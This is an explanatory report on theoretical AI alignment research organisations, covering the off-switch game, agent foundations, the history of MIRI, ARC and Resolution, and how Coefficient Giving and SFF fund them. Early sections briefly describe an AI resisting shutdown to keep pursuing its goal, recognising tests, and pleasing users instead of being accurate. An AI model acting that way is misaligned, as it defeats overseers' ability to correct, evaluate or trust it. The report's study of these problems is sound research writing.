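# Theoretical AI alignment research organisations: their funding, their output and doubts about their credibility

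## What do these organisations do, and what makes their research speculative?

Theoretical AI alignment research organisations are small institutions, most of them charities, that study the mathematics and philosophy of making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do what people intend. They publish definitions, proofs and arguments, and rarely run experiments on real AI systems. The first opened in 2000 and several others have followed, most of them funded by private donations. Critics have called their work weak, irrelevant and, in some cases, fraudulent.

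### The alignment problem

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers build modern systems by adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment difficult because the model may learn the intended aim or a different one that also scored well in training. If people reward a model for answers they like, for example, it may learn to be accurate or to please them, and both earn the same scores as long as the pleasing answers are true.

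Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts research programmes by the problems they address, which the *Shallow Review* website describes briefly. One is that human values are complex and depend on context, so a small error in specifying them could be catastrophic. Another concerns corrigibility, a system's openness to correction. A system that optimises for almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once switched off. It could resist without fearing death, as long as it had a goal and was competent enough to recognise shutdown as an obstacle.

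The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, separates alignment from the neighbouring field of AI control. Alignment research looks for ways to build systems that do not try to do harm, while control research looks for ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries.

### Theory and experiment

Empirical alignment research trains, tests or inspects actual AI models. For example, Arb Research lists an experiment in which Nevan Wichers and colleagues trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, on examples of bad behaviour. They added an instruction that openly asked for this behaviour. When they removed the instruction, the models misbehaved less than models trained on the same examples without it. Anyone with a similar model can repeat the test and may get a different result.

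Theoretical alignment research proceeds mainly by definitions, proofs and argument. The off-switch game, for instance, is a small mathematical model in which an AI system has a plan whose value to a person is U, but the system does not know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (value 0), or defer to the person, who knows U and will allow the plan only if U is positive. Carrying out the plan has the expected value E[U]. Deferring has the expected value E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than E[U] or 0, because the person blocks the plan when U is negative. A system that aims at what people want, but is unsure what that is, therefore does best by letting them decide whether to switch it off. If the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, carrying it out is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 6.

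The argument uses no experiments, and its weak points are its assumptions. If the person judges plans correctly only with probability p, deferring is worth 10p − 4 in the same example, and when p is below 0.6 the system does better to act without asking. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed*, also on Arb Research's list, objects that the system might not be certain of learning the person's real preferences by deferring.

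Agent foundations is the most abstract branch of this work. It seeks a mathematical account of goals, beliefs, decisions and agency that would apply equally to people, computer programs and machines nobody has designed yet. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, places it somewhere between mathematics and science, because it studies a real phenomenon using almost entirely mathematical or philosophical methods. Researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what computing machines in general could and could not do, and Altair doubts that experiments played any part.

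Other theorists do work that is closer to existing systems. MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, runs a theory track whose 2026 projects include proofs about how an AI system could show that its output is correct. Researchers in that group test their intuitions on very small models and often publish a theorem with an experiment.

### Why work ahead of the systems?

Experiments on present-day models may not show how more capable systems will behave. A more capable system might recognise a test, or find strategies that were beyond the weaker ones, and a safeguard that had always held might then fail. Engineers usually deal with such surprises by studying the failure and repairing the design, but theorists doubt that people would get the chance with a system capable enough to resist repair. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) rejects the conclusion that many drew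 from this, that researchers must solve the problem in advance, mostly by reasoning from first principles. It argues that most fields of study have made dismal progress without a steady supply of new evidence.

OpenAI relies mainly on improving safeguards as it releases its AI models, but it also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. The company explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale. On that view, theoretical research can be worth funding even if it will probably never be needed.

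Both camps appeal to the history of science. Altair points out that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first attempt. Participants in the debate under *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (2026) examined the same case in more detail and found it less clear-cut. The physicists understood beforehand that a chain reaction would grow exponentially past a certain threshold, but they could not calculate that threshold from first principles and had to measure it using experimental piles of uranium. General relativity is a better example for the theorists, since Einstein derived most of it before the observations that confirmed it, though the participant who knew the case well regarded it as an exception.

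A long reply to Altair's essay objects more directly. Altair says that current models do not display the phenomenon he studies, and that he cannot experiment on powerful agents because none exist. The critic answers that humans exist, as do AI models that are somewhat intelligent, somewhat agent-like and cheap to test, and asks why anyone should trust a theory of agency about a third kind of agent if it has no consequences for these two. Another reader defended Altair's method by listing ideas that began as pure thought, from Galileo's relativity to Turing's machines. The critic replied that experiments later corrected or confirmed them. The critic seems right, at least, that a general theory of agents should imply something about people that could turn out to be false.

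People can take the danger of AI seriously and still doubt theoretical research. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2022 worked at Open Philanthropy (the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), took the risk of an AI takeover seriously. But she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce it to be empirical, and was "quite skeptical of most theoretical alignment research" she had seen.

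### What "speculative" means here

Research is speculative when its usefulness depends on assumptions about future AI that nobody can yet check. Its distinguishing features are a long chain of assumptions between a result and its use, few experiments, and few outsiders able to check the work.

Arb Research's survey sets out the steps by which agent foundations research is meant to lead to safe AI. Researchers first reach a rigorous understanding of agents and of what it means for one to be aligned. From this they derive what is impossible and what conditions any aligned system must meet. Eventually they design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves. The plan also requires, though the survey leaves this out, that future systems resemble the agents in the theory and that developers adopt the design in time. Each additional requirement makes the plan less likely to succeed.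 If five requirements each have an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 17%.

Empirical work also depends on a chain of assumptions. Arb Research lists around ten for the everyday practice of improving a model by adjusting its outputs, including that progress will be smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive without practice. Several of these are as uncertain as any assumption in agent foundations. But empirical researchers learn within weeks whether a method works on the model they are studying, while theorists may have no such check for years.

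Experiments are scarce partly because many of the problems do not yet have a settled form. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) gives the example of counterlogicals, statements about what would follow if a truth of logic were false. Researchers have to decide by philosophical argument what properties a good account of them should have before there is anything to prove, let alone test.

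There are very few outsiders to ask. Arb Research estimates that most theoretical programmes have between one and ten full-time staff, and that one of them, the learning-theoretic agenda, has three. It estimates that over 500 people work full-time on the everyday practice of adjusting models. These are rough figures from non-specialists who spent about two hours on each entry, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A commenter on *Alignment megaprojects you're not even trying to have ideas* complains that it takes months for anyone else to formalise a result by John Wentworth, a well-known independent theorist.

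Even with more readers, this research would still be somewhat hard to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proof from conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. He considers this a comparatively weak test, and notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. A proof helps only in part, because a mathematician can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions without knowing whether those definitions capture what "goal" or "trust" ought to mean.

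### The usual organisation

A typical organisation has a handful of researchers, sometimes only one or two. It is either a registered charity or a project under a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives donations and keeps the accounts for a group without charitable status. The grants it receives tend to cover a single project or about a year, although some very large grants in 2026 were exceptions. The Alignment Project typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to OpenAI.

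Dependence on donors has a simple cause. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports, US federal agencies have little appetite for alignment research, so non-profits turn to people who already worry about advanced AI. Many of these funders and researchers know one another, and some live or work together. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

Most of the output appears outside journals. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a public archive that does not require peer review, or write essays for LessWrong, a discussion site with roots in the same community. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Its members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment research is not enough. Other machine learning papers also circulate on arXiv long before any journal publishes them, so posting there is not a sign of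 poor quality. The forums are more unusual, and they offer quick and detailed criticism, but mostly from readers who share the author's assumptions.

Transformer reports the reasons that researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, for avoiding the usual publication venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, do not know how to write machine learning papers, and are too busy. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) observe that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of reviewers, and that machine learning conferences are unlikely to accept a paper that improves no benchmark score. They are setting up a peer-reviewed journal for foundational work, with paid reviewers who will write a public guide to each accepted paper and its caveats.

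### Four different charges

The research is hard to check and its authors and donors often know one another, so people easily become suspicious of it, and their suspicions tend to be vague. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

| Charge | Example | Evidence needed |
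|---|---|---|
| The work is wrong | A proof contains a step that does not follow | A counterexample, or a specialist's check of the argument |
| The work is correct but useless | A theorem holds only for a machine with unlimited computing power | A comparison of the assumptions with real systems, and a search for anyone who has used the result |
| The work is not really research | A paper is full of equations whose symbols the author never defines | Attempts by independent readers to restate the claims and say what would refute them |
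| The organisation deceived its donors | A director reports results that the staff never obtained | Applications, reports and accounts, set against what the director knew |

Error is the most ordinary of these. In *Serious Flaws in CAST*, Max Harms criticises a proposal to make openness to correction an AI system's only goal. Arb Research counts the critique among the year's research outputs. Finding such a mistake is no reason to suspect anyone of dishonesty.

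It is much harder to show that a result is useless, because checking the proof again doesn't help and defenders can always say the result will be useful later. The critic who replied to Altair compares such results to an algorithm that is efficient in theory but too slow to run on any real input. He then asks why anyone should fund the field if it is only an attractive branch of mathematics. That is a fair question about priorities, but it is not an accusation of fraud, and donors who knowingly fund research that is unlikely to succeed have no grounds for complaint if it fails.

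Pseudo-research is text that has the form of research but whose claims are empty or do not follow. Its author may be sincere. Deception requires someone to make a statement they know is false or misleading, and an investigator can often establish this from emails and accounts without understanding the mathematics. Deception can also occur at an organisation whose theorems are sound.

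## How did the field grow from one institute to many?

### Two institutes, 2000 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He first wanted to speed up the development of machines more intelligent than people, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better values. Within a few years he dropped that assumption, and the institute began studying how to give such machines goals acceptable to people. For years it planned to build a safe superhuman AI itself, with a small team. It expected to switch on such a machine only once and so had to settle the machine's goals beforehand, which helps explain why it worked on theory from early on.

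In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. Its staff studied dangers to humanity as a whole, including AI, and wrote for both academic journals and the public. Transformer credits a 2003 paper by Bostrom with popularising the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them.

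FHI had to follow a university's rules on hiring and fundraising, while the Singularity Institute answered only to its board and donors. The Singularity Institute found many of its recruits online. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped draw them into the field.

In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on mathematics. It held workshops, published technical reports and employed a small group of researchers to work on questions such as how a program should reason about itself.

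*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, describes a partial shift in the field towards pragmatic and empirical work around the time OpenAI was founded in 2015. An early step was the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Newcomers could now work on alignment at a company or in a computer science department, so fewer of them needed MIRI.

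### Small groups from 2021

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In 2021 he left and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC soon had two parts, a theory group and a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The testing team became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023, and the theory group kept the name ARC.

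The theory group's method suits a small staff because it can rule out most ideas without programming them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects a proposed algorithm as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail. ARC acknowledges that this may miss methods that would work on real models. After a two-week visit, eregis reported in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that new researchers typically come for a ten-week trial before either side commits to a permanent job. eregis, who has a background in statistical physics, found that ARC ran much like a university computer science laboratory, with projects, regular meetings, papers and talks.

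Several other groups each formed around one person's research programme. David Manheim set up the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) in Israel in about 2021. Vanessa Kosoy led its work on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to prove what an agent can learn about its surroundings and how well it will then act. She later started the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) for the same programme. In 2023 Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, which aimed to formulate a mathematical goal that a superhuman system could safely pursue. Alex Altair, whose defence of agent foundations appears in the previous section, started the research group Dovetail in 2024.

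Timaeus and Simplex worked closer to existing AI. The founders of Timaeus began planning it in June 2023 and at first ran it remotely. Its researchers study how neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI, change during training. They use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded. They hoped to find when a network acquires a new ability or value, and so to build tests that would warn developers of dangerous ones. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex in 2024. They use computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to work out what a model has to represent internally to predict its input.

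Shai did part of his early work as an affiliate of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship programme that Nora Ammann and others started in 2021. The programme pairs philosophers, biologists, social scientists and others with alignment researchers for a few months, on the theory that these other fields already contain useful ideas about intelligence. It shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence in 2025.

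Most of these groups had fewer than ten staff, and some could hardly have continued without their founder. Groups this small seldom announce that they have closed, and their websites can stay online after the work has stopped.

### FHI closes and MIRI leaves research

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford's name had helped FHI to be taken seriously, but being part of the university also meant that the faculty could close it, whatever its donors wanted.

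In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it stopped supporting its agent foundations team, but it kept a group that studies how governments could verify and enforce limits on AI.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers that calls for a halt to developing superhuman AI. By the autumn of 2026, American politicians were seeking them out. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar that AI threatened human survival. Soares told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he went to Washington to meet one representative and that about six came in to ask him questions.

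Many of MIRI's researchers continued to work on alignment elsewhere. Evan Hubinger had already joined Anthropic, and he also advised Timaeus. Andrew Critch had moved to Russell's centre at Berkeley. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat continued to work on agent foundations outside MIRI, but for two years no large institution supported them.

### The founding wave of 2026

Around June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, launched a charity called Sequent with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, after learning that a friend's month-old company was already called Sequent. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

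Resolution planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, mainly in Berkeley. Even the lower figure is five times the size of ARC. Its founders said that no large organisation specialised in alignment theory, and that none of the small ones had yet affected how companies build their most advanced models. They gave several reasons for wanting a bigger one:

- AI systems can now do some of the research, but using them heavily costs a great deal.
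- AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with a group that cannot afford good security.
- Theorists in separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If they do so every six months and superhuman AI is a few years away, only a handful of exchanges remain.

The founders also wanted to keep the advantages of small teams, so they planned to give each of a few research directors control over a team's direction, culture and hiring, with Irving above them. They decided against joining an AI company because they thought research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, and because they expected to be freer to raise the alarm from outside if they found only obstacles.

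The organisation grew quickly. *Open Thread 445*, a notice on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in the summer of 2026 that the organisation had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff. It was also looking for a philosopher, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

Resolution also gave agent foundations a large institutional home again. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he is joining Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Their first projects concern what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superhuman AI arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying such AI. He also says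 that the team's decision to join does not mean it endorses everything else at Resolution.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute followed in September. Its scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who had won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July. After the award he announced that he would work on safety at OpenAI. He founded the institute with Critch instead, as Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety"), a German newspaper interview with Tsimerman. He still intends to collaborate with OpenAI, other AI companies and safety groups.

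The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). They will learn from the people who build the most advanced models and work with them on ways to measure the risks. The first semester begins in January 2027. A visiting programme can grow faster than a permanent staff because professors need not resign to join, but many of the visitors will presumably go home soon after learning the subject.

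The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new organisation, takes cryptography as its model. Shafi Goldwasser founded it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. RESI points out that codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined exactly what security meant and built systems that met the definition. It hopes to do the same for AI. It had not yet chosen the leaders of its working groups.

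ARC also wants to expand. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and leading ARC is now his primary role, according to Christiano and Wiblin. Jacob Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano expected the organisation to grow rapidly over the following few months. It still had only about eight employees in November 2026, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a *New York Times* article.

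In the table, a year under "Status" is either a recent year of activity or the last clear one. It does not mean that the group has since closed.

| Organisation | Founded | People | Line of work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (formerly Singularity Institute) | 2000 | Yudkowsky, Soares | Agent foundations until 2024, now policy and communication | Active |
| FHI | 2005 | Bostrom | Large-scale risks, including AI | Closed in April 2024 |
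| ARC | 2021 | Christiano, Hilton; about 8 staff | Mathematical explanations of neural networks | Active and hiring |
| ALTER | About 2021 | Manheim | AI theory and policy in Israel | Active in 2025 |
| Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) | 2021 | Ammann and others | Fellowships for scholars from other fields | Active in 2025 |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | Leake | Goals in mathematical form | Active in 2023 |
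| Timaeus | 2023 | Hoogland, Murfet | Singular learning theory | Merged into Resolution in 2026 |
| Simplex | 2024 | Shai, Riechers | Computational mechanics | Growing in 2026 |
| Dovetail | 2024 | Altair | Agent foundations | Active in 2025 |
| CORAL | By 2025 | Kosoy | Learning-theoretic agenda | Active in 2025 |
| Resolution | 2026 | Irving, Murfet; nearly 30 staff | Several theories, with experiments and automation | Active and hiring |
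| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Tsimerman, Critch; up to 30 visitors planned | Measuring and reducing AI risk | First semester in January 2027 |
| RESI | By late 2026 | Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Kalai | Safety guarantees modelled on cryptography | Starting up |

The field has grown less than one would expect from the number of new organisations. Resolution drew its first staff from a government team and an existing charity, and its agent foundations team includes former MIRI researchers, so much of its early growth came from people changing employers. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute and RESI should add more newcomers, since they recruit from university departments that have rarely worked on alignment.

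### Why the field grew

Training programmes increased the supply of junior researchers. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS programme rose about 20-fold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The programmes also taught some people how to run organisations. Alex Holness-Tofts, a founder of Resolution, had earlier co-founded LASR, a research training programme, and built a recruitment service that filled more than 50 jobs in AI safety and governance, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

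Training alone does not explain the wave of 2026, because large organisations also need experienced people to lead them. Timaeus complained of a shortage of senior researchers and mentors in 2023, and Resolution's founders said much the same in 2026. They acknowledged that they might worsen the shortage by competing with smaller groups for the same people, and they do not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision. If experienced researchers all move to one organisation, graduates of the training programmes may have fewer people to learn from.

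Some of the experienced people came from mathematics. In November and December 2025 Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson ran a six-week programme on AI safety in Sydney. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* explained that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way into the subject. Kosoy gave a series of lectures, researchers from Anthropic and the UK institute took part, and Goldwasser spoke in the final week. Within a year both Murfet and Goldwasser had helped found new institutes. This suggests that the groups of 2026 grew out of existing contacts, though the programme itself may not have caused the new institutes to be founded.

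Many of these mathematicians were afraid of AI. Tsimerman had co-written a paper in 2025 on what he called "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity (BetaKit, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). He told a newspaper that he considered AI safety the most important question of our time.

They had also watched AI become good at their own work. In May 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made an important discovery in geometry, on a problem Tsimerman had tried to solve. He called it "a really impressive piece of work", according to Hemmadi.

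Mike Winer had a similar experience earlier. In February 2023, he was about to begin a prestigious post in theoretical physics when he read about a new chatbot and became convinced that AI would overtake him at everything he was good at. After several miserable months, he called a childhood friend who worked at ARC, and in 2024 he moved to California to join it.

Winer now tries to recruit others. According to Antena 3, he told visiting mathematicians that he saw about a 50% chance of people losing control of powerful AI within five years, and a 1% chance that ARC would help to prevent catastrophe. He argued that a 1% chance of saving humanity was probably more important than anything else they could do. One visitor, the statistician Reese Pathak, answered that he was due to start a university post that could become permanent, though he wondered what universities would be like in a few years.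 Winer's argument depends on percentages that are personal guesses. If ARC's real chance is one in a million, a talented statistician might do more good elsewhere.

Declining academic prospects also make it easier to leave, since a mathematician who expects machines to soon prove most theorems gives up less by changing fields. This motive is unrelated to whether alignment theory works, so the arrival of famous mathematicians is only weak evidence that it does. They can probably judge whether a problem is deep or a proof is sound, but few of them have much experience with real AI systems.

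Money let these people act on their worries quickly. Timaeus started on $142,000 in 2023. Three years later Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving also provided the first $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Without a donor of that size, neither Resolution nor the institute could plausibly have planned for dozens of people so soon.

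Governments also contributed. By early 2026 the UK institute's Alignment Project had £27 million, some of it from companies, for about 60 research projects, Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The team that ran the fund learned which theorists wanted support and what they wanted to study, and several of its members then left to found Resolution.

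## Who pays for the research, and on what terms?

Most of the private money for theoretical alignment research comes from two fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Smaller funds help individuals and new groups, and British public bodies have run two large programmes since 2024.

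### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2016 it gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as the largest it had received to date. MIRI hoped to double its research team with this grant, together with a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson and other donations.

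Open Philanthropy had kept its earlier grant to MIRI small because it doubted the value of the research and found its quality hard to judge. In 2017 it nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, which implies a budget of about $2.5 million. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could decide how to spend it, and MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries. General support suits theorists, who can seldom predict which problem they will solve, but it gives the funder few agreed results to check.

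Another grant to MIRI, of about $7.7 million over two years, followed in 2020. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy made two grants to Timaeus for operating expenses, totalling $1.557 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. These were large sums for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million in 2024 on all technical work on alignment and human oversight of AI systems. Much of that work was empirical.

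The grants of 2026 were far larger.

| Recipient | Date | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years, general support |
| MIRI | 2020 | About $7.7 million | Two years, general support |
| Timaeus | January 2025 | $1.557 million | Two grants for operating expenses |
| Resolution | July 2026 | $160 million | $108 million base, and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs |
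| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | September 2026 | $10 million | Initial funding |

Resolution confirms both parts of its grant. The total is about 43 times MIRI's 2017 grant, not adjusted for inflation, and 13 times Transformer's estimate for the whole of 2024. A third of the money is conditional, which protects Coefficient Giving if Resolution cannot find enough good researchers. That is a real possibility because senior people are scarce.

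Resolution plans to pay well above the usual rates at charities and universities, though it will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It will also buy a lot of computing to run AI systems that help with the theory and to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it does not intend to train large models. The base grant includes a small budget for regranting, which means that Resolution will pass the money on to recipients it chooses. This money will support alignment research elsewhere and services that the whole field shares.

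### How SFF turns scores into grants

According to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), Tallinn created SFF largely so that other people would make the decisions about his donations. He could then talk to people without worrying that they were trying to raise money from him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, evaluated applicants as an SFF recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders. Six worked on a general track. Three worked on a Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and three on a Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people. Recommenders on any track could support any eligible applicant. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

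1. An organisation applies. Researchers without a charity of their own must first find a fiscal sponsor.
2. A trusted person whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen decides whether to give the applicant an advance, known as a speculation grant. Without one, an application seldom goes further.
3. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation. The first $50,000 usually does more good than the tenth.
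4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
5. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender.
6. A computer program simulates the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, a recommender gives a small sum to the applicant for which that recommender would value it most.
7. Tallinn makes any final changes, and SFF deducts the advance from the grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says advances usually arrive within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. For a group with two staff and little cash, the advance may matter more than the final grant.

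Suppose recommenders A and B each have $150,000 to allocate among applicants X, Y and Z, and each turn moves $50,000. (In 2021 the program moved $1,000 at a time.) The recommenders value each successive $50,000 as follows.

| Recommender | Applicant | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| A | Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A | Z | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
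| B | Y | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | Z | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A goes first and pays X, which is worth 10 to A. B then pays Y, which is worth 7 to B. A pays X again, because a second payment to X is still worth 8 to A. B now prefers a first payment to Z, worth 6, to a second payment to Y, worth 5, so B pays Z. A then pays X a third time, and B pays Y again. X ends with $150,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $50,000.

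B saw no value in X, but X received the most. Z had the highest average score for its first $50,000 and received the least. If the program had averaged the two sets of scores before paying anyone, each applicant would have received $100,000. The result also depends on how much Tallinn trusts each recommender. If A had $200,000 to give and B had $100,000, X would receive $200,000 and the other two $50,000 each.

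SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This helps speculative research, which rarely appeals to everyone. But the recommender most enthusiastic about an organisation is also the one most likely to have overestimated it. SFF offsets this slightly with a simulated recommender that averages the recommenders' estimates. This simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

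The method can also reward applicants for asking for more. Suppose the value of an extra dollar to an organisation falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the largest sum it could use. If that sum is $400,000, an extra dollar at $200,000 is still worth half as much as the first. If the organisation says it needs only $200,000, an extra dollar at that level is worth nothing, and the organisation will probably receive less than it needs. Recommenders who notice the problem can correct for it by changing the shape of the curve.

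They have little time to notice such things. Mowshowitz worked well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not investigate every promising applicant seriously, so he relied on rules of thumb. In 2021, when the round he took part in allocated $9.6 million, he had struggled to find enough worthy applicants. By 2025 there were more good applicants than SFF could fully support, even though the round exceeded its planned $10–20 million by a wide margin.

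### What the theorists received

An analysis of the 89 organisations in the 2025 round, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), found that about 86% of the money went to work on AI. Theoretical research received only a small part of this:

- Sam Eisenstat's research programme: $593,000
- Timaeus: $276,000
- John Wentworth: $258,000
- The Agent Foundations Field Network: $244,000 for two projects
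- David Lorell: $230,000
- James Payor: $202,000
- CORAL: $140,000
- ALTER: $82,000

These add up to about $2 million, or 6% of the round, and some of that money paid for experiments or policy work. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, received as much as all of them together. MIRI received $1.607 million, but by then it had moved from research to policy and public communication.

SFF also made many of its grants depend on other donors. Under a matching pledge, Tallinn adds a fixed amount for every dollar that the organisation raises elsewhere, up to a limit and before a deadline. MIRI had until the end of 2025 to raise $1.392 million, which he would match dollar for dollar, and this match made up 87% of its award. Timaeus chose a rate of 75 cents per dollar, so it had to raise about $275,000 to collect the full $206,000. Applicants who accepted such terms received a scoring boost,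 because the program counted the outside money as part of the benefit.

SFF hopes that matching will bring in new donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF. This works only if the pledge persuades people to give more than they otherwise would. A supporter who had already planned to give MIRI $1,000 adds no new outside money by giving it before the deadline.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows other donors how the program would have spent a larger budget. With another $5 million, it would have given ALTER only $10,000 more. With another $15 million, it would have given ALTER $260,000 more, over three times its actual award, and Timaeus $450,000 more. The recommenders evidently thought these groups could use the money, but ranked many other uses of it higher.

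SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million for 2026. That amount includes new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so a larger total would not necessarily mean more money for alignment.

### Smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and gives mostly small grants, often to individuals. A grant is a useful first step for a researcher who wants to spend a few months on an idea before starting an organisation. The fund is not fully independent of the larger funders. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 other donors gave it, up to $3.5 million.

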